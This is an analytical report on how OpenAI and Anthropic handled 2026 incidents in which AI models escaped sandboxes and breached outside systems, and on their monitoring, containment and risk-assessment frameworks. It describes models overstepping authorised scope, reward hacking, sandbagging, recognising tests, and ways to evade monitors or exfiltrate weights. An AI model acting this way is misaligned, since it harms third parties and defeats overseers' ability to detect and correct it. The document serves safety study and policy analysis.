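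The model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the gap more fully. Before the incident, the company concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were its staff's use of models and its most advanced reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

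A company that wrongly thinks a model is incapable of escaping sees little reason to monitor it and may also settle for a weaker sandbox. Containment and monitoring are then likely to fail together.

Version 2 of the framework requires safeguards to reduce the risk throughout development only for models at the Critical level, and in July OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. For High models inside the company, it has rules on security against theft and on large-scale internal deployment, but these did not clearly cover a test.

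Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded on 14 September that the existing frameworks had been useful for their time but dealt mainly with deploying finished models rather than with developing them, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power*.

Going without monitoring is particularly risky during testing, because testers often remove a model's refusals and give it good tools to elicit its capabilities. Without monitoring, safety depends almost entirely on the sandbox.

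### The three safeguards of 18 August

In its August post, OpenAI described three safeguards. Monitoring detects concerning behaviour so that people can respond, alignment makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, and security limits what a model can access or affect. Monitoring and security are forms of control.

OpenAI changed its **security** first. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also began to require stronger sandboxes for code written by models, and networks designed so that one compromised component would not open a path to the internet. The strictest rules applied to cybersecurity work and to Astra, the model that OpenAI would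 soon rate Critical.

**Monitoring** now has several steps. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity for every token, or small piece of text, that it produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Most activity gets only a check that uses little computing power, much as Shah and colleagues recommended.

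OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to inference compute, the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web called this "a fifth of the machine", which is too high as a share of all training compute, because training also uses computing power to update the model's weights and the estimate leaves that out.

The post also contains two time limits of 30 minutes:

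- OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system picks up concerning activity.
- For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Even if both limits are met, up to an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the decision to pause. The second limit also rightly requires staff to stop the work unless they can show that nothing is wrong.

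OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule would cover a test like the one in July. But it still depends on an estimate of capability, so OpenAI could again leave a model unmonitored by underestimating it.

**Alignment** work now covers more of the training process. OpenAI said it was improving the systems that score a model's behaviour, training models to be more honest about what they have done, and discouraging reward hacking, in which a model scores well without achieving the task's purpose. The July attack resembled large-scale reward hacking, if METR is right that the agents were mainly focused on the scoring.

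OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never paused parts of its development because of safety concerns before. After the two weeks, safety lead Mia Glaese said that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal".

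OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but that the incident had made them more urgent. By November it linked the two more closely, writing that it had significantly restructured its research systems after the incident. Both statements fit the dates, since OpenAI concluded only on 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and had already stopped some research work by then.

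### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that goal an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and the arguments cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

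Google DeepMind requires safety cases before it releases certain models or puts them to high-risk internal use. OpenAI's proposed guidelines apply earlier, during training. But they cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

OpenAI's alignment recommendations start with the training tasks. If a task has a flaw that lets a model score well by cheating, training may reward the cheating and make it more common. OpenAI therefore suggests that both AI agents and people check the tasks for such flaws, and that developers adjust the scoring to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

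For containment, OpenAI recommends testing the sandboxes with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. This makes sense because a sandbox that contained an earlier model may not contain its successor. The testing can itself be dangerous, so OpenAI says a safety analysis should come first.

OpenAI wants a live monitoring system with high recall, meaning that it catches nearly all harmful actions. Tuning a system this way usually produces more false alarms, and each serious one can take up staff time or stop a run. The company also proposes an alert that would notify someone on call and automatically pause the affected run before it causes harm.

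Several of the recommendations are meant to keep the evidence in a safety case reliable:

- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide what it is really doing.
- Developers should track how often a model recognises that someone is testing it, and set levels at which this would block further progress.
- They should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.
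- They should be able to find everything a misaligned model has contributed to, such as training data it wrote or answers it graded, so that they can undo the effects.

The last of these addresses the concern Google DeepMind raised about a misaligned model passing its faults on to its successors.

OpenAI also proposed a new approval process for training runs, in which several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The reviewers would include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause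 automatically.

A veto is a stronger check than the Safety Advisory Group's advice, which the chief executive can overrule. However, all the named reviewers work for OpenAI, and most of them have research to deliver. The performance reviews are presumably meant to counter this by rewarding them for safety as well. OpenAI had already begun to apply the guidelines but expected to keep changing them.

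### Which layer matters most at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, extends the scheme from training to the whole life of a model. It describes four layers of protection and refers to alignment, monitoring, sandboxing and system-level controls when explaining how the layers work together. The main change from the August scheme is that OpenAI now distinguishes its research sandboxes from the controls on models that people use for real work.

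| Stage | What the model can reach | Protections that matter most | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox, with no live internet access during training | Sandboxing and monitoring | OpenAI cannot yet rely on the model's alignment |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems, if employees allow it | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring | Employees need this access for practical work |
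| External deployment | Customers' computers and data, for example through the coding agent Codex | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings | Many more people use the model, for many more purposes |

During research, OpenAI limits a model's permissions, runs the model's work on virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computer, and cuts the entire cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape or to communicate with agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI considers training without live internet access the responsible approach, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

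The same isolation would make a model nearly useless to an engineer who wants it to fix code or answer questions about a project. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment as access widens. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the controls and monitoring in internal deployment focus on data leaks, attempts to bypass security restrictions, and sensitive information sent to unauthorised destinations. Companies use similar measures for their own employees, who also have wide access.

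OpenAI shifts towards alignment for two separate reasons. By the time employees use a model, OpenAI has more evidence about how it behaves, and strict containment has become impractical regardless of that evidence. If commercial pressure to use a model grows faster than the evidence, OpenAI could end up relying on alignment only because it has given up strict containment.

A safety review before each new stage is supposed to prevent this. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards, and considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in these decisions, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. But the post gives no figure for sufficient protection, so it leaves nearly as much to judgement as the Preparedness Framework did.

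The move from research to internal deployment seems the hardest to justify. Most of the evidence about a new model's alignment comes from sandboxes, where it has few opportunities to do serious damage and may recognise that it is in a test. Employees then give it access to real systems. OpenAI's proposal to track how often models recognise tests would help show how reliable that evidence is.

Google DeepMind treats alignment as the main protection against misalignment and control as the second line of defence. OpenAI roughly reverses this order during research. This seems safer for a model whose behaviour nobody has had time to study, but it makes OpenAI depend heavily on its sandboxes.

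### How the safeguards have held up

The sandboxes failed again on 20 September, a month after OpenAI had announced stricter ones. A research model in training exploited a fault in the network's configuration and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

Infocom, a Greek outlet, cites a TechCrunch report that links the pause to a series of security problems, including unauthorised access to government websites. In another case, an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task, and users' images leaked.

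The September failure supports OpenAI's view that a developer should not rely on sandboxing alone. A network has many settings, and a capable model can search them for mistakes. The failure does not show that the new containment was worthless, since OpenAI was still introducing it and the model's access was limited.

Monitoring worked much better. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes and that someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. In July, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model at all.

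OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through the new system. The system raised an alert around 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Even if staff had then taken the full 30 minutes to decide, more than a day would have remained before the break-in.

This result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what it had to find, so the replay is weaker evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack. The July agents also took a long time to reach their target, and a faster attack might be over before anyone had read the alert.

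OpenAI has since reduced the delay between deciding to stop a research workload and stopping it. In November it introduced Control Room, which can stop a workload from producing further outputs within 35 seconds of an instruction. Control Room works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to build a shutdown mechanism into each project. The slowest steps are now detecting a problem and deciding what to do about it.

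The long-term outlook for monitoring is less good. Monitorability depends partly on whether a model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI considers a model more monitorable if it states in its reasoning that it will cheat than if it leaves this out. On 30 November, the company said that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, but it gave no figures.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that one reason for concern is that advanced models may do more of their computation without writing out their thinking, which would leave less for a monitor to read. The classifiers that inspect internal activity could still work, but the automated investigators that read the model's reasoning would have to rely more on its actions, and a monitor that responds only to harmful actions responds late.

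### What the alignment work aims at

If monitoring becomes less reliable, more depends on alignment. On 29 October, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. CNA reported that the spec now has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. A model should understand what its users, developers and OpenAI intend and value instead of just following instructions literally. The July agents failed at this, because no reasonable reading of their task included breaking into another company.

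Human agency means helping people make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. Honesty also makes control easier, since people can supervise a model better if it tells them what it has done and what it does not know. OpenAI wants models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations while remaining subject to human oversight. The Model Spec thus combines alignment based on values with alignment based on instructions, which the Preparedness Framework lists separately.

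The Model Spec describes a goal, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect it. The company was exploring new training methods to help models internalise the Spec's values.

OpenAI gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. In late September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

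OpenAI withheld the model, which was presumably valuable, because of its behaviour rather than how much it could help an attacker. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for misalignment, so in practice the company applied a stricter standard than the framework requires.

The case also shows that alignment does not always improve from one version to the next. GPT-6 Astra never went after the forbidden targets in OpenAI's decoy test based on the July incident. If the reported results are right, the later model had trouble with the same general kind of limit, so a good result for one version is not strong evidence about its successor.

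### The missing framework

The new rules are spread over several blog posts. OpenAI has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since August to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. The Next Web reported that outside organisations would take part. In September, OpenAI said it was also working on a framework to codify its practices for safety cases.

The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November do not include a rewritten Preparedness Framework, and the company's 30 November proposal does not mention one. Version 2 still seems to be current.

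The delay is understandable, since OpenAI has been changing its practices every few weeks and a framework written in August might already be out of date. But the framework has procedures for oversight and reporting violations, while a blog post only describes what the company is doing or thinks developers should do. For example, OpenAI could drop the rule against live internet access in training without amending its framework.

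### Could a perfectly aligned system escape human control?

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed standards for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how intelligent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. They write that "even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI," something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

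This claim is surprising if alignment is supposed to solve the problem, but Altman and Brockman are worried that people could lose the ability to direct what happens even if no one attempts any harm. The simple calculation of expected harm leaves out that loss. In that calculation, a perfectly aligned model would have no chance of making a harmful attempt, so control would have nothing to stop.

The claim also seems to conflict with OpenAI's own definition of alignment, which includes remaining responsive to human oversight. A perfectly aligned model in this sense would stop when people told it to, so it is unclear how it could be out of their control.

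One answer is that people need to understand a system to direct it. Suppose a model designs a new financial system and submits it to a government for approval. The model is honest and would accept any correction, but no official understands the design well enough to suggest one. The officials still have the formal power to stop the model, but they have lost most of their ability to judge when they should. They may approve everything if earlier proposals worked well and rival countries are adopting similar ones.

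According to Business Today, Altman said that he and Brockman strongly disagreed with the idea of slowly handing control to AI. He said that preventing this would mean accounting for competitive pressure and for both accidental and deliberate transfers of control.

A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend. People may never be able to confirm that a system far beyond their understanding is perfectly aligned. Graders already risk accepting wrong answers from a model that knows more than they do, and this risk grows as the gap in knowledge widens. So even someone who believes that perfect alignment would be enough has a reason to limit the gap until there are better ways to check for it.

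The stronger version depends on what people want from control, which is a value judgement that no safety test could settle. Someone who cares only about good outcomes might be content with a benevolent system that nobody understands. Altman and Brockman want people to keep their agency and decide their own future, even if an AI could decide well for them.

### What the proposal would change

If Altman and Brockman are right, alignment and control are not enough, even together. A developer would also have to limit how capable its models become, at least until people can supervise them. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve.

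They also propose that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, so a company that could no longer monitor its models would have to fix this before building more capable ones. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said that monitorability and alignment would limit progress in the near term, and that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to become.

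The thresholds in the companies' frameworks mostly describe particular dangerous abilities. Altman and Brockman would tie theirs to general capability instead, and they think perplexity is the most promising basis for measuring it, alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next, then:

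perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the correct next piece a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct piece a probability of 1 would score 1.

A developer can calculate the measure with little computing power and follow it throughout training, so it could give a warning before anyone has tested the model for particular dangers. But according to the TechCrunch report that Infocom cites, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that figures from different companies are hard to compare. One reason they are hard to compare is that the result depends on which text a company uses and how it divides that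 text into pieces.

OpenAI published its progress on the measure, despite the commercial sensitivity, as a step towards a shared standard. TechCrunch objected that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A shared threshold would need at least a common test and someone independent to run it.

The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Amodei had presented his plan for legislation only hours earlier. Without enforcement, OpenAI's proposal faces the same collective action problem that Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. Altman and Brockman recognise this, saying that the September pause put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage and that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards.

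OpenAI would benefit from standards that also slow its rivals, which is a reason for caution about its motives, but it had already paused without such standards. On 22 November, Pachocki had also called for developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements they would need before each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

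The proposal's strongest promise is that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. This is not yet an if-then commitment, because it does not define superintelligence, give a level of perplexity at which the company would stop, or specify who would decide that people had lost control. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

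It also fits awkwardly with another part of OpenAI's plans. In August the company expected models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models, so that safeguards could keep up with increasing capability, which human engineers probably could not manage on their own. But if people have to understand AI systems to control them, they also have to understand the models that guard the others. Otherwise, a limit based on monitorability could permit models that only other models can monitor.

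## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: how much rests on alignment and how much on control

OpenAI has described which protections it relies on at each stage of a model's life, but it has not estimated how much risk remains with all of them in place. Anthropic's policy requires it to make such estimates regularly. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than sixty pages to misalignment. The company makes eight claims there, most qualified by a term such as "likely" or "very unlikely", and concludes that the risk is low.

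Anthropic's previous estimate was "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised it because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In the most serious, Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

### From an affirmative case to a regular report

The argument goes back to the affirmative case that Anthropic's older policy required once a model could do entry-level research. In 2024 Anthropic published rough sketches of such a case. They describe a developer that can no longer rule out that its model could sabotage the company's work. The developer can't simply test the model for bad intentions, because a model that can sabotage research may also be able to sabotage the test.

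In one sketch, the developer watches the model's internal activity for signs of deception and never uses those signs in training. Anthropic thought none of its sketches fully succeeded.

Anthropic did a practice run for this kind of report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that the company had deployed by that summer and found a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that their misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

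The sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic again judged the risk very low but not negligible. It removed some passages from the public version but showed them to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to its technical staff more broadly. METR also read the unredacted text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places.

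In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, written under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than for its earlier models. The August report rated the risk higher again.

### What could go wrong

The threat is a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it, on its own initiative, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. A model that falsified the results of safety research, for example, might hurt nobody until the company relied on those results to release a more dangerous successor. Anthropic considers eight pathways, which fall into pairs:

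- **Safety research:** a model holds back effort across much of the work, or sabotages particular projects.
- **Later models:** it plants code that would help a misaligned successor, or corrupts the successor's training data.
- **Escape from oversight:** it copies its own weights out of the company and operates independently, or keeps running unnoticed on Anthropic's systems.
- **Other organisations:** it undermines research at another AI developer, or decisions in a major government.

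The argument mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an internal model that Anthropic calls "Model 2", both as they stood on 15 July 2026. Anthropic considered Model 2 slightly more capable overall and, according to Axios, did not plan to release it. Keeping Model 2 inside the company does little to reduce this threat, since six of the eight pathways run through Anthropic's own work.

### The eight claims

Anthropic divides misalignment that arises by accident into three kinds. Known misalignment is bad behaviour that the company has already seen. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model across a wide range of situations. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the calculation is roughly:

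risk = chance that the models have it × harm they would cause if nothing stopped them × chance that nothing stops them

Anthropic adds the results together, along with the risk from pathways it has not thought of and from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers. The table gives the eight claims with Anthropic's own confidence words. The last column is an interpretation.

| | Claim | Confidence | Rests mainly on |
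|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong covert capabilities | "Unlikely" | Capability |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | "Low" | Alignment |
| 3 | The models have unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment | "Very unlikely" | Alignment |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | "Low" | Alignment and capability |
| 5 | Anthropic would prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | "Likely" | Control |
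| 6 | Anthropic would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | "Somewhat likely" | Control |
| 7 | The threat modelling covers the important pathways | "Sufficient" | Completeness of the list |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | "Low" | Control, and a lack of motive |

Claim 1 isn't a term in the formula, but Anthropic needs it to interpret most of its other evidence. Covert capabilities are the abilities a model would need to undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to assess and restrain it. If models can't hide much, the fact that nobody has found severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none, but it is very weak evidence if they can.

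For known misalignment, the first term of the formula is high because Anthropic has seen examples. Claim 2 is that the harm would be small. When models misbehaved, they seemed to be trying too hard to complete their task, and Anthropic saw no sign of hidden aims. Anthropic makes an exception for sandbagging, which is inherently hard to detect.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four separate arguments:

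- Earlier models came from similar training and did not show severe pervasive misalignment, which makes it "unlikely" in the new ones.
- When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, their bad behaviour was not subtle, and the company doubts that ordinary training would go so far. It calls the danger "somewhat unlikely" on this evidence, and became less sure after the Hugging Face incident.
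- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the particular training of these models produced such misalignment, because a model would have to behave badly in use without having done anything similar in training.
- The alignment assessment gave misalignment many opportunities to show itself. Anthropic believes the assessment works even when models suspect a test, and rates misalignment "unlikely" on this evidence.

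None of these arguments alone justifies "very unlikely". Anthropic reaches that conclusion by combining them, which is legitimate to the extent that they are independent. Suppose each of the four findings is three times as probable if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. Together they would cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of 81. If two of them always occur together, the factor is only 27. The record of earlier models and the alignment assessment overlap in this way because both depend on Claim 1. A model that was good at hiding its misalignment would have produced clean results in both.

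The evidence for Claim 4 is similar but weaker, since tests can easily miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Anthropic therefore also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and that its current models are not capable enough to do so.

### The argument from control

Claim 5 is the main argument from control. For reversible harm from use inside the company, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, that many of them would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, and that the company would notice at least one and act in time.

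The number of attempts matters a great deal. If a model makes n attempts, a share m of them happens under monitoring, and the monitor notices a share d of those, then:

chance of noticing at least one = 1 − (1 − m × d)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic monitors half of the attempts and notices a fifth of those. Each attempt then has a 10 per cent chance of being noticed, but the chance of noticing at least one in twenty is 88 per cent. Fairly poor monitoring can therefore support a confident claim that at least one attempt would be noticed, provided that the chance of noticing each attempt is independent of the others. A monitor with a blind spot may miss all twenty for the same reason.

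Detecting a problem late also helps little if the damage is permanent, so Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately. It expects such harm to come from a model that escapes with its weights or keeps running unnoticed inside the company, and thinks it would probably stop either in time. It considers sandbagging unlikely to cause a catastrophe and possible to catch. Anthropic says it is only "somewhat likely" to prevent irreversible harm from models used outside the company, but it thinks customers use them less and more conservatively than its own staff do.

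Claim 6 is much weaker. Anthropic considers itself only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned across most situations and nobody knew. Safety in this case therefore depends mostly on models not being misaligned in this way.

Claims 7 and 8 cover the remaining risks. Anthropic's case that its threat modelling is complete is essentially that it looked hard for other pathways. It also thinks that people would have little motive to plant misalignment in a model and would struggle to do so undetected. The point about motive is more convincing for an employee than for a hostile state.

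### What follows if a claim fails

Anthropic relies on control for much of its protection against misalignment that it has already seen or that appears only occasionally. Its protection against the worst case, a model that is badly misaligned everywhere without anyone knowing, comes almost entirely from alignment.

If Claim 5 is wrong, Claims 2 and 4 still limit the expected harm, but if Claim 3 is wrong, only Claim 6, which is weak, remains to prevent a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe. It would be worse if Claim 1 were wrong, because that would weaken both Claim 3 and Claim 6.

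To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of severe pervasive misalignment and a 40 per cent chance that nothing would stop the harm. The chance of both is 0.4 per cent. Now suppose the test results are the same, but the models have strong covert capabilities. Clean results are then weaker evidence of alignment, so the chance of misalignment might be 5 per cent. Monitoring also works less well, so the chance that nothing stops the harm might be 90 per cent. The chance of both is then 4.5 per cent, about eleven times as high.

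Much of the argument therefore depends on what the models cannot do, though the claimed inability is narrower than before. Shah and colleagues expected that developers would no longer be able to argue that their models are incapable of serious damage. Anthropic still makes a version of that argument in Claim 4, but relies more on the models being incapable of hiding.

### The limits Anthropic concedes

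The company lists four ways it might be wrong. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. They might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Some forms of context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

The third of these could directly undermine the alignment assessment. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that some of Anthropic's models recognised when they were being tested and changed their behaviour. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but admits that its ways of measuring this awareness are imperfect. It also thinks models may know more about its monitoring than researchers believe, which could make it less confident that they can't exploit gaps.

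Models might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Kumari explains that Anthropic does not assume the motive would be sinister, since some of these tests require a model to act dishonestly and it might be reluctant to do so. But a model might also underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. This would undermine Claim 1, because the model would be hiding the covert capabilities that Anthropic was trying to measure.

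A post on Redwood Research's blog examines the same difficulty in the April update on Mythos Preview. Anthropic had concluded that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, partly because its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. The post considers separately whether the assessment is reliable. It adds that current assessments are not critical, because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but it won't help with much stronger models.

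Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment and included the review in the report. Claude may well have found mistakes in the reasoning, but its opinion should count for little on Claim 1, because a model with strong covert capabilities could write a reassuring review.

### METR's review

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside assessment of the misalignment argument. The reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. They could therefore check whether the conclusion followed from the evidence Anthropic presented, but not whether Anthropic had presented it accurately.

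METR has had better access at other times. For its updated review of the automated research section in the February risk report, METR saw five passages that were missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions.

The blogger thezvi sums up METR's verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. These judgements are compatible, because someone who doubts that "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" add up to "very unlikely" may still think that models like Mythos 5 cannot yet cause a catastrophe. But this agreement supports the conclusion more than the method, and Anthropic will need the method to assess more capable models.

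Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to its comments but did not change their conclusions. The veto still matters because the public might never have learned of a review that Anthropic blocked.

METR published its review of the automated research section on 5 November, under better terms. The reviewers saw extensive non-public data. Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed any and whether the review's findings depended significantly on it.

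### The breaches: alignment or containment?

About two weeks before the risk report came out, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how this happened. The models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the open internet. As is standard for such tests, they ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models.

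In a letter to Congress, Anthropic at first blamed the incidents on containment, writing that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, a critic whose list of complaints about Anthropic thezvi reproduces, notes that the company later walked this back.

Anthropic's analysis of 31 August was more critical of the models. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, the company identified two alignment problems that may have contributed. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence against their original assumption in a way that let them keep the assumption. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk real damage to reach a goal.

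Anthropic also blamed the design of the tests. In some cases a real website had the same name as the fictional target, which made it harder for a model to identify what it was allowed to attack.

Both alignment and containment failed. A correct network setting would have prevented the breaches, and so would a model that stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. The misconfiguration came first and was a human mistake, but it does not excuse what the models did next. Developers want aligned models partly because containment sometimes fails.

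The letter's wording is defensible in a narrow sense. The models pursued the goal that the test had given them, and neither motivated reasoning nor recklessness implies a secret aim. Shah and colleagues count harm as a mistake if the model could not have foreseen it, and these models had some reason to believe that nothing real was at stake. But they also had evidence that something was, and they explained it away, so what they had been told does not fully excuse them.

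Dario Amodei conceded in his reply to Calvin that some items on the list were mistakes. thezvi thinks he was including the letter among the things Anthropic could have handled better.

The Office of Rep. Casar was dissatisfied too, and in a follow-up letter it listed questions that it said Anthropic had not fully answered. It asked whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, what the models' instructions and reasoning contained, and how close one model had come to obtaining funds. It also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents.

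There were at least four breaches. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models also had internet access. The company discovered the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a January breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further case of similar severity.

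### What the breaches mean for the argument

The January breach went unnoticed for about seven months, which casts some doubt on Claim 5, because the claim depends on Anthropic noticing at least one harmful attempt and acting in time. However, the four-step argument is about use inside the company, whereas an outside partner had built these tests, and none of the breaches amounted to a catastrophe.

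The problems that Anthropic identified weaken Claim 1 less, because they do not involve concealment and Anthropic could find the breaches by searching the transcripts. Monitoring can fail even when a model is not skilled at hiding, and the delay here seems to have come from not looking in the right place.

Claim 2, that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, was perhaps premature. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the real internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the claim, and its September assessment did not cover them either.

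The August analysis also contains evidence about how such behaviour arises, which matters for Claim 3. ITmedia reports that in February 2026 Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Mythos Preview and undid three days of training. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks it trains models on) for about a month. It found reward hacking, broken tasks, wrong settings or similar problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using.

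To see what these flaws could lead to, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which reward hacking had occurred or seemed possible. In simulations, the model tried to leave its sandbox, attack internal and outside systems, and change its own reward function. It also tried to get around safety monitoring to beat its tasks. Neither the model before this extra training nor Anthropic's released models behaved this badly.

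This shows that enough ordinary flaws in training tasks can produce serious misalignment, so the third argument for Claim 3 depends on how thoroughly Anthropic has removed such flaws from its environments. But the misbehaviour was visible in simulation, which supports the view that severe misalignment would be hard to miss. Anthropic does not consider reward hacking the only possible cause of the breaches.

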